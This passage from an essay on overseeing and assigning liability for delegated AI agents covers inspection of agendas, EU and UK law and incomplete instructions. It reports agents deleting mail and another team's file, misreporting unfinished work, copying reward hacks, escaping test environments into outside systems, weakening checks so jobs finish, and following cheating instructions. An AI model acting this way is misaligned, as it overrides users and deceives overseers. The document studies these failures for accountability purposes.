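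Each of the 12 refusals is defensible, yet the assistant has turned away 90% of the students and 15% of the other people. It filled the slots in the order requests arrived, which favours people who can plan ahead, though nobody told it to put students last.

The head could read all nine notes without noticing anything odd. She finds the pattern when she sorts the week's refusals by who was asking. Baum and colleagues see finding such patterns as the main work of inspection. Through it, she learns that she considers supervising students part of her job, though she never wrote this down. Inspection also reveals cases the agenda left open, such as a student and a journalist who want the same hour, and gives other people a chance to object.

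So she writes a second version:

- Purposes: Students come before press enquiries.
- Authorisation boundaries: Keep six of the 18 slots for students until the day before.
- Considerations: Students can seldom ask far in advance, and a short delay may hold up their work for weeks.
- Escalation triggers: Send an alert on the same day once two students have been refused in one week.

If the same requests arrive the following week, six students get a meeting. The assistant alerts her at the second refusal, and she can decide whether to make room for the remaining students. But it now turns away eight of the other people instead of three. If one of those eight is a collaborator with an urgent question, she will need a third version.

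Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specifying an agenda, running the system and inspecting what it did a spiral, because they expect each round to refine the agenda. They want the cycle to repeat over several timescales. A user might check some actions during a session, read the log at the end of the day, look for patterns over a longer period, and rethink the whole agenda when her job changes.

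The improvement is not automatic, because a new line can create a problem elsewhere, as the reserved slots did. Nine students also went without supervision so that she could learn to write the second version. She might have needed several such weeks if she had not thought to sort the refusals by sender.

### Three demands on the technology

An agenda has no effect by itself, so Baum and colleagues rely on the model's training, checks built into the agent, and outside barriers such as permissions and alarms to make it effective. They also set three requirements for the technology as a whole.

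*Articulability* means that the principal can express the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions and can outweigh one another. A closed list of rules doesn't meet this requirement, even if it gives the right answers. A language model seems well suited to it, since the head can type in whatever reasons she likes, but it is less certain that the model will apply them. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others, who found that language models did well on neatly presented moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features when these were mixed with other detail, which makes up most of a real inbox.

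*Inspectability* means that a person with limited time can compare what the system did, including across many actions, with what the agenda says. A million machine-readable justifications would not allow this, nor would a plain list of sent messages, since the head needs to be able to group refusals by sender. Even a readable record may come too late to help. Summer Yue could clearly see what the agent was doing as it deleted her mail. In her screenshots, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes, the agent labelled one of its own commands a "nuclear option".

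*Modifiability* means that a change to one consideration takes effect reliably and soon, without retraining the model. Yue's case suggests how hard this can be, since a principal who cannot tell which instructions are in force cannot know whether her latest revision has changed anything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and had not yet worked out whether she had missed one. Then the instruction she wanted to keep, to ask before acting, dropped out of the agent's context.

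### Who answers for which failure

Baum and colleagues divide failures according to where in the cycle they occur, and this largely determines who has to answer for them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or does not suit the principal's role | It never mentions students | The head of the group |
| Translation | The technology does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software reduces "students can seldom ask far in advance" to a keyword filter | The provider |
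| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda during the run | It attaches a file despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | She never opens the log, or the log is unreadable | The head if she was careless, the provider if the record was unusable |

If the head specifies or inspects carelessly, she may deserve blame as well as owe an explanation. If none of the four failures occurs and the assistant still causes a kind of harm the head had to guard against, she must answer for it even though she is not at fault. This is the strict moral answerability that Kiener defends.

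It makes sense to hold providers responsible for what happens during a run, because often only they can fix it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of how such interactions fail, describes how a journalist kept trying to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat back to ordinary searches while it declared its love for him. The eventual remedy was a limit on session length, which the journalist could not have imposed during the conversation.

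However, it is not always clear who the provider is. Yue's lost instruction looks like a translation or compliance failure, since she had stated it plainly. But OpenClaw is a harness, and the harness and the model may come from different makers. When Huang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw with another harness, NullClaw, one model's average success on incompletely specified tasks rose by 8.6 percentage points and another's fell by 8.1. A failure may therefore come from a particular pairing of harness and model, which the user sometimes chose. Baum and colleagues would say that several parties can each be fully answerable, which may be right but doesn't settle who has to repair the fault.

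Errors become even harder to attribute if the assistant passes part of its work to a second agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* notes that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than errors in a person's direct decision.

### Paperwork that looks like control

A written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a list of revisions will impress an auditor even if nobody uses them. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They cite work by Faas and colleagues on how keeping a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions the human did not really control, and they accept that their own proposal could also turn into "oversight theatre".

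They reply that three features of the proposal make the pretence easier to detect. An agenda with reasons differs visibly from a compliance form, and an inspection for patterns differs from one that merely produces records. The principal also has to answer for harm even if she completed the paperwork. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because it depends on someone investigating. The head has little reason to expose her own neglect, and a student who received one polite refusal does not know that anything is wrong. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that affected people need recognised standing and resources before they can challenge a system, and that technology cannot supply either.

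A better test is suggested by their own definition of an effective agenda, which is that the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. An outsider could remove the line about students from the agenda, then run the assistant on last week's mail with both versions, without sending anything. If the refusals were the same, the line had no effect on them. A year of inspections without a revision would be a weaker warning sign, since the agenda might have been good.

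Doing the work properly takes time. If the assistant saves the head five hours a week and she spends three of them on inspection, she gains two hours. Baum and colleagues say that her institution must treat the inspection time as non-negotiable, and they expect the system to fail in practice if she has to manage without support.

Baum and colleagues also concede that current technology may not be good enough. They cite tests in which Shapira and others catalogued eleven kinds of failure in live agents, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Such false reports undermine inspection because the principal depends on the record. Baum and colleagues conclude that today's systems seem to meet the three demands at most in a trivial sense. They say that if a high-risk system cannot meet the demands, people should delay deploying it and leave the standard as it is. They leave open whether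 deploying it anyway would break the EU's AI Act.

This makes their position much stricter than it first appears. A company cannot satisfy it by writing a long agenda for a hiring agent and then using the excuse that the software sometimes loses track of the agenda. The mail assistant is probably not high-risk, so the head could presumably keep using hers.

Arora and colleagues propose that a team record why it needs an agent, and why nothing simpler would do, before it specifies what the agent may decide. In her case, a web page with six bookable slots might be enough for the students.

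## The view that liability should not depend on control

Even if the head of the research group does everything Baum and colleagues ask of her, her assistant can still cost somebody else money. They say that she then owes an answer, but they leave open who should pay. Some lawyers would decide this without asking whether anyone could have controlled the system at the time. They would make a person or company pay because it chose to delegate, sold the product, or profits from the market in which the harm arose. Having to pay would not imply that the payer did anything wrong.

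### When everyone took care

In EU countries the standard rule is liability for fault. Under this rule, according to Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, a victim must prove that the other party was at fault, that he suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. Fault usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If the maker tested the mail assistant thoroughly and the head of the group instructed and checked it properly, a claim against either of them fails for lack of fault, and the victim bears the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that leaving the loss with the victim is also a policy choice.

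Suppose the assistant forwards a collaborator's unpublished manuscript to a stranger, and the collaborator loses a patent worth €50,000. If a human secretary had carelessly sent it, the collaborator could probably have claimed compensation from her employer, because many legal systems make employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if they supervised the employees well. A program cannot legally be negligent, so replacing the secretary with software deprives the collaborator of this claim, which Beckers and Teubner want to restore.

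The leak to the two flatmates is a harder case. Treating software like an employee doesn't help the collaborator, because even a careful secretary could have caused the leak. He would need a rule that imposes liability regardless of care.

### Three regimes

Beckers and Teubner propose three liability regimes for AI. They think a single rule would be too crude, because delegating a task to one program creates different risks from working closely with a program or trading in a market full of them. They also oppose a separate rule for each kind of machine, because legislators would then act on whichever issues had political attention. A pedestrian hit by a car might have strong protection while a patient harmed by hospital software had none.

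| Regime | When it applies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| User's liability | Someone delegates a task that requires the program to make its own decisions. The program acts wrongfully, in a way no programmer could foresee or explain. The act breaches a duty of care and causes the damage. | The user alone |
| Network liability | People and a program work so closely together that nobody can attribute an unlawful decision to either, or trace the damage to one contribution. The victim can prove that their joint decision caused it. | Usually the producer first, which can then recover shares from the other participants |
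| Industry fund | Neither of the other regimes applies. Interacting programs together breach a duty and cause damage. | A fund that the industry finances and a regulator runs |

Under the first regime, the user pays because she took the risk of delegating, whether or not she could have prevented the mistake. The requirement that no programmer could foresee or explain the act comes from Teubner's test of autonomy. Compensation covers financial losses as well as injuries and property damage, so the collaborator could recover the value of his patent. The maker remains liable for defects under separate product rules.

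This view requires the law to treat the program as capable of performing its user's duties and breaching them. Beckers and Teubner would give the program a limited legal status for that purpose. They think courts could do so without new legislation, as courts have done for some associations of people.

One example of network liability adapts the Panama Papers, in which journalists used software to sort a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. In the invented version, the software classifies the documents as intended and the journalists review them diligently, but their combined work leads to an accusation against someone who did nothing wrong. The victim could sue the news organisation or the software's producer, whichever was at the centre of the network. The participants would then divide the cost according to how much each benefited from the work and how much control each had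 over it.

The boundary between these two regimes could reward people for keeping bad records. The head of the group pays alone if she keeps a log showing that the assistant chose the wrong recipient, but the producer pays first if she and the assistant edited the message together and no record shows who did what. A court could hold a missing log against whoever should have kept it, but Beckers and Teubner's conditions don't include such a rule.

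### Li Ki-kan's trading computer

Beckers and Teubner apply the user's liability to a dispute over a computer called K1. In 2017 VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong tycoon Samathur Li Ki-kan, hired a Monaco firm, Tyndaris, to manage an account by following K1's signals. An Austrian software house, 42.cx, had built the system, according to *When Good Models Do Bad Things*. K1 searched news and social media for signs of investor sentiment and used them to predict the market. VWM wanted no human intervention, to keep emotion and bias out of the trades.

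Trading began in December 2017, and VWM's notional investment peaked at $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018 after a stop-loss order, which closes a position automatically once losses reach a set level.

Under Beckers and Teubner's rules, Tyndaris had delegated its contractual duty to manage the portfolio, so it would have to pay for any breach by K1. VWM would not need to prove that anyone at Tyndaris had been careless. But it would still need to show that the stop-loss order was wrongful, which Beckers and Teubner assume. Fund managers often lose money without breaching their contracts, and a stop-loss order is meant to limit losses. A court might ask whether a competent human manager would have placed the same order, though VWM had chosen K1 because it didn't want a human manager's judgement.

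No court decided any of this, because the parties settled in May 2020, before the trial, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). Beckers and Teubner describe the case as Li suing the broker, but Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM then counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do. Citing the parties' pleadings, Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) reports that they also disagreed about whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent manager, how thoroughly it had tested K1, and how much human intervention would have been appropriate.

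The case is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the law. A judge does not need to know why the computer placed a particular order to decide whether a salesman exaggerated. VWM's main complaint was about what people had said and done before K1 started trading, and ordinary contract law already deals with that.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators reported later that year that a fund company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

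In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing set off the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to trading programs that were built alike and reinforced each other's decisions faster than anyone could intervene. Punishing Sarao did not change how those programs interacted, and he could not have compensated every investor who sold at the lowest prices.

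Supporters of this view would instead compensate victims from a fund. Firms that make or use trading programs would pay a small market access fee based on their market share. The regulator in charge of the fund could also order firms to change their systems, for example by slowing their programs down. The proposal is modeled on the US Superfund, which pays to clean up polluted sites.

Investors could claim only if the interacting programs had broken a law or trading rule. This condition stops the fund from insuring everyone against falling prices, but it is hard to reconcile with Beckers and Teubner's description of the problem, in which each program behaves correctly by itself. If no program broke a rule, either the investors get nothing or a court has to find that the programs together breached a duty that none breached alone. Beckers and Teubner don't explain how a court would do that.

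A fee based on market share also gives firms little reason to make their programs safer, because a firm that spends money on safety pays the same fee as a careless rival with the same market share. The regulator's orders would have to provide that incentive instead.

### What a precaution is worth

Economists judge a liability rule partly by the precautions it leads people to take. Suppose a research group's mail assistant has a 1% chance each year of leaking something and costing an outsider €50,000. The expected harm is €500 per group. The maker could add a check for confidential material at a cost of €200 per group, which would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to €200. The check prevents €300 of harm for €200, so it is worth adding. Whether the maker adds it depends on who has to pay for a leak.

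| Who pays for a leak | What the maker does | Expected yearly cost per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leaves out the check, which would save it nothing | Outsiders lose €500 |
| The maker, only if it left out the check | Adds the check | The maker spends €200, and outsiders lose €200 |
| The maker, in every case | Adds the check | The maker spends €200 and pays €200 in damages |
| The user, in every case | Adds the check only if users can recognise it and will pay for it | Without the check, the user pays €500 |

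The head of the group cannot build the check herself. She could read the outgoing mail, but if that takes €400 worth of her time and prevents only €250 of harm, it isn't worth doing. She can also stop using the assistant. If it is worth €450 a year to her beyond its price, she will give it up rather than face €500 in expected damages. With the check, she would pay €200 more for the product and expect to pay €200 in damages, leaving her €50 better off than without the assistant. So if she cannot tell which assistants contain a check, making her liable leads her to give up a product that would have been worth having.

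If the user can tell which assistants have the check, she will buy one that does, which gives makers a reason to add it. Her liability can therefore improve the design indirectly. Herbosch doubts that users will know enough for this to work well with complex AI, because developers can't fully inform users about a system they can't fully predict.

Buiten and colleagues would place liability on the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. They expect this to be the maker more often as AI takes over decisions from users, though users still choose where and when to run a system. The German law professor Herbert Zech likewise argues that liability should follow control of the risk. Control thus matters even to lawyers who would drop the requirement of fault, because they ask who can make harmful messages rarer, even if the maker could not have stopped a particular one.

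Beckers and Teubner reply that delegating and manufacturing create separate risks, and that each party should pay for the risk it creates. This works if a leak caused by the missing check counts as a product defect and the law compensates that kind of loss. If either condition fails, the user bears the whole cost.

### Fault or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm whether or not she took care. In principle, liability for fault can encourage just as much care. Buiten and colleagues imagine a company whose system does €1 million of harm when it fails. A 1% risk of failure would best balance the cost of precautions against the harm, but the company allows a 5% risk. Four fifths of that risk is due to its carelessness, so after a failure a court could order it to pay four fifths of the harm, or €800,000.

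The company's expected payment is then 5% of €800,000, or €40,000. If it reduces the risk to 1%, it is no longer at fault and expects to pay nothing. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay €50,000 at the higher risk and €10,000 at the lower one. Under either rule, it saves €40,000 by reducing the risk. However, the fault rule requires a court to know both the actual risk and the lowest achievable risk, which it can seldom work out for a new kind of software. Under strict liability, the court only needs to know the harm. Buiten and colleagues therefore prefer strict liability where failures are rare and affect many people at once.

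Some countries already apply strict liability to the owners of animals and the operators of aircraft and nuclear plants, often with a ceiling on damages or compulsory insurance. A dog's owner pays for the harm it does, even though she cannot predict its behavior, because she keeps it and is in the best position to restrain it.

Beckers and Teubner object that strict liability would make the operator of a program pay for risks that programmers, producers or a whole industry created. In finance it might also make her pay for every loss, including those from lawful trades. They have a point about finance, because an investor who could reclaim any loss would be gambling with someone else's money. But legislators could avoid that problem by limiting strict liability to injury and damaged property, as they often do.

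More generally, strict liability can discourage useful products. Herbosch gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that reduces accidents overall. Its maker would have to pay for the accidents it causes but would receive nothing from the cyclists it avoids hitting. He suggests that society might cover part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. Buiten and colleagues say that liability can also help a new technology, because people are more willing to use a product when its maker has a reason to make it safe.

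Any liability rule works less well when several companies each have to take care. In another of Buiten and colleagues' examples, the chance of a €1 million accident is 3% if two companies are both careful and 5% if either is not, so care by both prevents €20,000 of expected harm. Suppose one company makes a language model and the other makes the software that runs it, and that taking care costs them €12,000 and €4,000. Both should take care, since the total cost of €16,000 is less than the harm prevented. But if they share damages equally, care saves the model's maker only €10,000, so it won't take care, and then the other company has no reason to either. Network liability could have this effect, because it divides the cost among the participants.

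Buiten and colleagues propose charging each company for the full increase in risk. After an accident that both could have made less likely, each would pay €400,000. Skipping the precaution would then cost the model's maker an expected €20,000, more than the €12,000 it would save. A court would again need to know the probabilities.

### Making the program pay

Another proposal is to make the program itself a legal person, sometimes called an e-person, that can own money and owe damages. Legal personhood doesn't require feelings, since companies already have it, and a victim can sue a company without finding out which employee made the mistake. If a trading program had to hold $25 million in reserve, a client could claim against the reserve, and the manager, the software house and their insurers would work out among themselves who should refill it.

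Compensation would come entirely from the reserve, though, and a law could require the same money from the program's owner without creating a new legal person. Legal personality may even leave victims worse off, because an owner could give each program a few thousand euros, keep the profits and let the program go bankrupt after a serious accident. Beckers and Teubner would make a program directly liable only if it came to act in its own interest, and they add that searching for the guilty e-person among thousands of interacting programs would be hopeless. The limited legal status they propose for programs would make the user pay instead of the program.

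Courts have been reluctant to treat a program as separate from its owner. Collyer Bristow reports that Air Canada suggested its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument that a Canadian tribunal found remarkable and rejected.

### Herbosch's defence of ordinary liability

Herbosch thinks much of this debate exaggerates how different AI is from other products. Lawyers often say nobody can foresee what a learned system will do, but he replies that people can generally foresee the type of output, even if they can't foresee each instance. Anyone could have predicted that the mail assistant would sometimes send a file to the wrong person, though not that it would send that manuscript to that stranger.

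Herbosch finds precedents for the other difficulties too. Victims of AI may struggle to prove what caused their harm, but so do patients who claim that bad treatment stopped them from recovering, and courts have found ways to handle their cases. US law distinguishes a design defect, which affects a whole product line, from a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which the maker is liable even if it took every precaution.

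He also rejects treating AI agents like employees, as Beckers and Teubner's first regime does. In his scheme, someone who never chose to deal with an AI system, such as a patient or a cyclist, could claim against both its developer and the person who used it. The user's duty of care would grow with what the developer had told her. For highly complex systems, such as autonomous vehicles, he thinks strict liability for the developer is probably best.

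Herbosch's defence of ordinary law is less conservative than it sounds, because he keeps the existing categories but uses some that don't require fault. His argument about foreseeability solves only part of the problem. It shows that the head of the group should have guarded against misdirected files, but if she did and one still got through, she was not negligent. The collaborator then needs a claim against the maker, and whether he has one depends on what product liability covers.

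### Product liability in the European Union

The new EU rules on this are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered products first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

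The directive treats software as a product, which settles a long dispute over whether the old rules covered downloaded programs. Its introductory notes, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, count the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking into account any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

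The most important change for delegated systems is that makers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software that remains within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to send updates is enough to count as control. Suppose a robot mower learns from its garden to ignore small obstacles and injures a child a year later. If the maker could have corrected the software in the meantime, it cannot escape liability by showing that the mower was safe when it left the shop.

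Claims also become easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume whichever of these the victim has shown to be likely. The maker can try to rebut that presumption.

Even so, the directive does not make the maker pay for all the harm its software causes. A mail assistant that makes one mistake in 100,000 messages may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The maker is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control, though member states may remove this defence for some products. Buiten and colleagues note that some scholars consider liability for defects to be disguised fault liability.

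The directive also lets only natural persons claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A European who lost her private photographs to a runaway agent might recover some compensation. The collaborator cannot claim for his patent, and VWM could not have claimed for its trading losses. They would have to rely on contracts and national law, which the directive leaves in place.

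### Three other legal instruments

A second proposed EU law would have helped some of the people the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in national courts. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The proposal still required fault, so it would not have helped a victim when everyone had been careful. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree.

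Contracts raise a different question, whether a person is bound by a deal her software made. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the law attributes a system's action to the person who used the system to carry it out, however little she controlled that step.

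The Model Law makes an exception for surprises. When the mail assistant orders 500 microscopes and the group needed five, the supplier cannot hold the head to the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't. In an earlier Singapore case about a trading program, which Simmons & Simmons describe, the judge looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the relevant code. That made sense because the program was "largely deterministic", but it wouldn't work for a learned system, where nobody writes the relevant code. The Model Law avoids this problem because its test depends on what the user expected, but it doesn't cover harm to outsiders.

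The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in matching responsibility to control. While a government-authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. She must still insure the car and take over when it signals her to, and it must give her enough time to do so. The company that holds the authorisation is responsible for keeping the car's driving safe and legal, and regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

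Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist does not have to prove that the person in the seat was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer, which has more money and better lawyers than the cyclist, has to argue about who was in control.

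## Can instructions written beforehand cover what the system will meet?

If the head of a research group gives her automated assistant instructions that fit the mail it receives, it is less likely to leak a manuscript, whoever would be liable for the leak. Wood thinks a user can decide enough in advance to stay in control. Baum and colleagues expect a user's first instructions to be inadequate and rely on the user to revise them. People who want someone to be able to intervene doubt that any instructions will still fit the situation even a few hours later. Which of them is right depends on how many gaps the instructions have and on what the system does when it reaches one.

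### Contracts and their gaps

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. An ideal contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people can't normally write one. Suppose a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means this to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, though the agreement states neither exception. Nobody can think of everything, and covering even the foreseeable cases takes time. Some conditions are useless in a contract because no court could check them. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather settle the point then.

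The objectives designers give machines have gaps for much the same reasons. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that scores what the system does. OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

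People and machines act differently when their instructions leave something out. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because vases do not affect its reward. A worker who is paid per box, under a contract that also doesn't mention vases, walks around it. She knows that her contract includes terms nobody wrote down. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. A court would also read unwritten terms into the contract, so she and her employer can sign a short one without worrying much about what it leaves out.

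A rule against breaking vases would not solve the robot's problem. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who might believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can consult the norms around them, as the worker does. They think building one community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

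Machines have made some progress since 2018. A current language model will answer sensibly if asked whether a removal worker should walk around a vase, but it may not act accordingly in the middle of a job. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. A human colleague would probably have checked with the other teams first, but the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

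Agents can also pick up bad norms from their teammates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six models, that could see their teammates' submissions. Cheating meant passing an automated check without properly doing the task. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

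Longer instructions don't always help. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whom Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, showed that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can damage the part that isn't. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the head of the group could tell her assistant to answer everything within an hour, and train or choose it by that measure. It would then reply quickly even to some messages that needed a day's thought.

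### A simulation that has to finish

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gives a more technical example from scientific computing. It is hypothetical, but he considers it realistic. An agent must rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It can read the output, change the settings and resubmit the job.

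The simulation might fail because of a physical instability, or because a conservation check shows a drift. (The total energy of a closed system should stay constant, so a gradual rise in the simulated energy means the calculation is wrong.) The agent could then add numerical damping, which smooths out oscillations whether or not they are real. It could loosen the tolerance, which is the error the program accepts before it moves on, or it could drop the check. Each of these changes might let the job finish, but it would hide a problem the physicists needed to know about.

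Forbidding the agent to change the tolerance would prevent good repairs as well as bad ones. The original tolerance may have been one part in a billion when the problem needed only one part in a million, in which case loosening it is the right repair. But allowing the agent to change the tolerance would permit bad repairs too. The physicists want a change that a competent colleague would accept. Whether a change is acceptable depends on why the run failed, which they didn't know when they wrote the instructions.

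Instructions written beforehand can still solve part of the problem. DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. If the agent cannot edit the conservation check, and a separate program applies it to every finished run, the agent can no longer drop the check as a shortcut. Extra damping might still pass the check if it smoothed away a real instability that the check does not measure.

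DeBardeleben also thinks that personal consequences, as well as knowledge, restrain human scientists. A scientist who hides a failed check knows that it may later damage her career. An agent has no career, and when engineers retrain it or restrict its tools after an incident, they are repairing a product. This would explain why a model can have full knowledge of vases and still lack one of the worker's reasons to walk around them.

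It is less clear how much this matters. Scientists' careers also depend on getting results, which gives some of them a reason to hide a failed run. DeBardeleben admits that the pressure of accountability is often weak and not always fair. He also does not want to give machines a stake of their own, because a system with a position to protect might hide its defects.

DeBardeleben interprets a real incident from July 2026 in the same way. During an internal security test at OpenAI, an agent got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for solutions to the test. He argues that, on the available evidence, the model kept pursuing the objective it had been given after its containment failed, rather than going rogue as some people said.

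Instructions can also describe the situation incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Adding more limits to the instructions would not have corrected that false description.

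### When policy becomes code

Public agencies met the problem of incomplete instructions long before they had AI agents. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that turning a policy into code changes the policy. A program cannot apply an ambiguous rule, so programmers have to settle every ambiguity, usually without legal training. They also tend to replace standards that call for judgement with rules a computer can apply. Citron described benefits software in Colorado that contained hundreds of incorrect rules. The public had no chance to comment on them, as it would have had if the state had changed its regulations.

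Suppose a law lets officials accept a late application if the applicant has a good reason. The programmer turns "good reason" into a menu with three choices: illness, bereavement and postal delay. A woman whose house flooded has a good reason, but the menu doesn't include it. The legislature may have left the phrase open deliberately, as parties to a contract sometimes do, but the menu limits it to three reasons.

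An agency that uses a language model could give it the law's exact phrase, "good reason", and the woman would have a better chance. The policy may still change, because the model has to interpret the phrase in each case. A lawyer can read the menu and object to it, but the agency may not discover how the model interprets "good reason" until it has counted a few thousand decisions. That interpretation could also shift when the supplier replaces the model, even though nobody has edited the instructions.

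### What people ask a machine to do

In the examples so far, the people writing the instructions meant well, but having to instruct a machine can also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. Most used a game in which a participant sees ten die rolls in private and reports them. Each report earns money, from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average across the ten rolls, and reporting ten sixes earns 60.

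In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it through one of three interfaces.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
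| A machine with training examples | Chose one of three sample datasets: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine with a broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, of 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who cheats with explicit rules has to write that a one should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave those details to the machine. The explanation is incomplete, because even explicit rules made people less honest than they were when reporting for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

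The dial may exaggerate the effect. It had seven settings, and presumably only the end setting counted as honest, so a person who chose a middle one may have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as a lie. However, the pattern held when the researchers relabeled the dial and when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The stakes were only a few cents, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to business fraud, though the ranking of the interfaces is more likely to.

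Mail assistants take instructions in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less discouraging. When 390 people wrote them for the die game, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description. That is close to the rate for explicit rules. People did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a second game, participants declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they told human agents to declare (85.0%).

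Machines were much more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models followed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, and newer models may refuse more often. But a principal cannot count on a machine to refuse a bad instruction, as a person might.

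The researchers added warnings to try to make the models refuse dishonest requests. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. Anyone who relies on such a ban has to predict the specific kind of lie the model might tell.

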